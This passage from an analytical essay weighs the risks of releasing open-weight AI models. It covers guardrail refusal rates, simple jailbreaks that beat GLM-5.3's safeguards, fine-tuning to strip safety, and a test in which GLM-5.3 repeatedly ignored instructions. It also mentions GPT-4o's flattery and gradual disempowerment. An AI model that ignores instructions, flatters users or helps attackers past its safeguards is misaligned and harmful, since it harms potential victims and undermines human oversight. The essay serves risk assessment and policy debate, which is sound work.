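If the 57% covers all 27 models equally, the 25 with guardrails refused about 61% of the time. Removing the guardrails therefore makes a large difference, but an attacker can get much of the same help from an ordinary model by claiming to be a researcher. Whether a model's weights were public mattered less. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot.

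The two models without guardrails would have given fewer than 200 answers between them, and they don't represent the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Most of the 26 kinds of misuse are also far less serious than mass killing. The organisation has separately recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. We can't tell from the total how many of those people would have died without AI's involvement, or how many of the attackers used open models.

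Newer open models have weak safeguards even before anybody modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues, who don't work for a competitor, met no refusals while building their Firefox attacks.

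GLM-5.3 is also the most capable open model that the security company Irregular has tested. It completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. This is relevant to the risk from agents, though ignoring an instruction is very different from working against people.

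### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make them as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the larger model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

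The results were reassuring at the time. In both fields, the modified model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

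This was a much better test than asking an unmodified model harmful questions, because it accounted for a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to the models of that summer. Fifteen months later, open models had hacking skills close to those that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones has another weakness. If each release is only 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after ten releases the danger has risen by 63%. A fixed threshold, like the one OpenAI also used, avoids this problem.

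### Does one more open model add much risk?

The case for releasing weights rests on added risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, applied this argument to GLM-5.3. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, there would have been more attacks, but they would have accelerated an existing trend.

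A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) answers mostly no, with some nervousness. Lambert concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a long and expensive change in how companies secure software. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

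Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used one after the safeguards of closed models stopped it analysing an attack on its own systems. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that it can help people secure their systems. AISI points out that organisations can rely on open models not to change. Open models are also cheaper, which helps criminals as much as it helps a hospital with a small security budget. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model.

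The opposing argument is that developers can't take back published weights if the risk turns out to be larger than expected, whereas those who wait can still publish later. AISI calls the risk from releasing weights persistent and irreversible. But waiting leaves defenders and researchers without the model in the meantime, and a rival may release something similar anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

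Lambert's quiet month is decent evidence about widespread cybercrime, which ought to show up quickly if open models had made it much easier, but poor evidence about rare disasters. Even if a model created a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be a 99% chance that none happened in the first two months. The added-risk argument is therefore strongest for harms that happen often enough to measure. For biological attacks, which could do far more damage and have little precedent, the argument depends on tests and judgement, and the permanence of a release should weigh more heavily.

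### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of it to begin with is more robust. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, while their performance on others stayed normal. It also withstood researchers' attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after the main training.

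The models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find, and much less when an attacker already has the right papers and needs help understanding them. *Deep Ignorance* recommends combining filtering with other defences for this reason. An attacker with more data and computing power than the researchers used might also overcome the filtering. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering works as well on a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights and may be able to work out some of what its training data left out.

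Hacking is a harder case than biology. A company can remove papers on dangerous viruses from a model's training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but finding a security flaw takes largely the same knowledge as fixing one.

In October 2026, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training, so Moonshot probably made the reduction at that stage. *Deep Ignorance* found that defences added then are much weaker. Moonshot also left the original K3's published weights unchanged, so anyone who prefers that model's hacking skills can keep using it, as people did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

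### A slow loss of influence

The slow risk is that institutions gradually stop serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, even without a criminal or a rogue AI agent. Each replacement may look sensible by itself because it saves money or matches a competitor. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers could lobby for laws that favour companies over workers.

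This risk depends on the systems that most people and institutions use, so how widely models beyond public pressure are used matters more than whether any single copy exists. They probably account for a small share of use at present, because hosted products and official releases handle far more work than uncensored derivatives and come from developers with reputations to protect. An uncensored model on a hobbyist's laptop has almost no effect on how banks, newspapers and ministries make decisions.

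Even if the public can pressure a company to change its model, that helps little when nobody objects. The flattering version of GPT-4o caused a scandal because the change was sudden and absurd. If OpenAI had made its model slightly more agreeable every month for three years, people might well have liked each version and never compared the last with the first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests a reason why scandal could stop restraining companies altogether. A company that sells mainly to other companies' AI agents and employs few people would have much less to fear from an angry public. The public would then lose its influence over hosted models too, even if no model weights were ever released.

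### Can scandal prevent a harm that happens once?

Scandals usually follow harm, and the company then fixes its product to prevent a repeat. If the first harm is a catastrophe, the fix comes too late. Scandal could help only if people reacted to an earlier warning, such as a failed plot, a smaller attack or an alarming test result.

The tests described above can provide warnings about misuse and agents. The developer of a hosted model can act on an alarming result at any time before a disaster, but with an open model, the developer can change every copy only before publishing the weights. That may be months or years before anyone uses them to cause a disaster. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release.

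Kimi K3 offered a rare chance to act before a model's weights were released. Moonshot made it available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart published joint results showing that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, and that its guardrails didn't stop it from trying to build attacks. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July. Three months later, after more criticism of open models, Moonshot decided to reduce the next version's hacking skills, but there is no public evidence that the criticism was the reason.

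Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking skills, saying it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later got past those controls easily, which suggests that the delay achieved little.

Warnings about events that haven't happened are also easy to dismiss. Lambert collected predictions from April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the wrong hands, and criticized the people who made them because no disaster had followed. A warning can look exaggerated because it led a developer to fix the model and prevented the disaster, or because developers ignored it and nothing happened for a year. One of the bills in Congress would let the government require tests and approval before release, without waiting for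 the public to be convinced.
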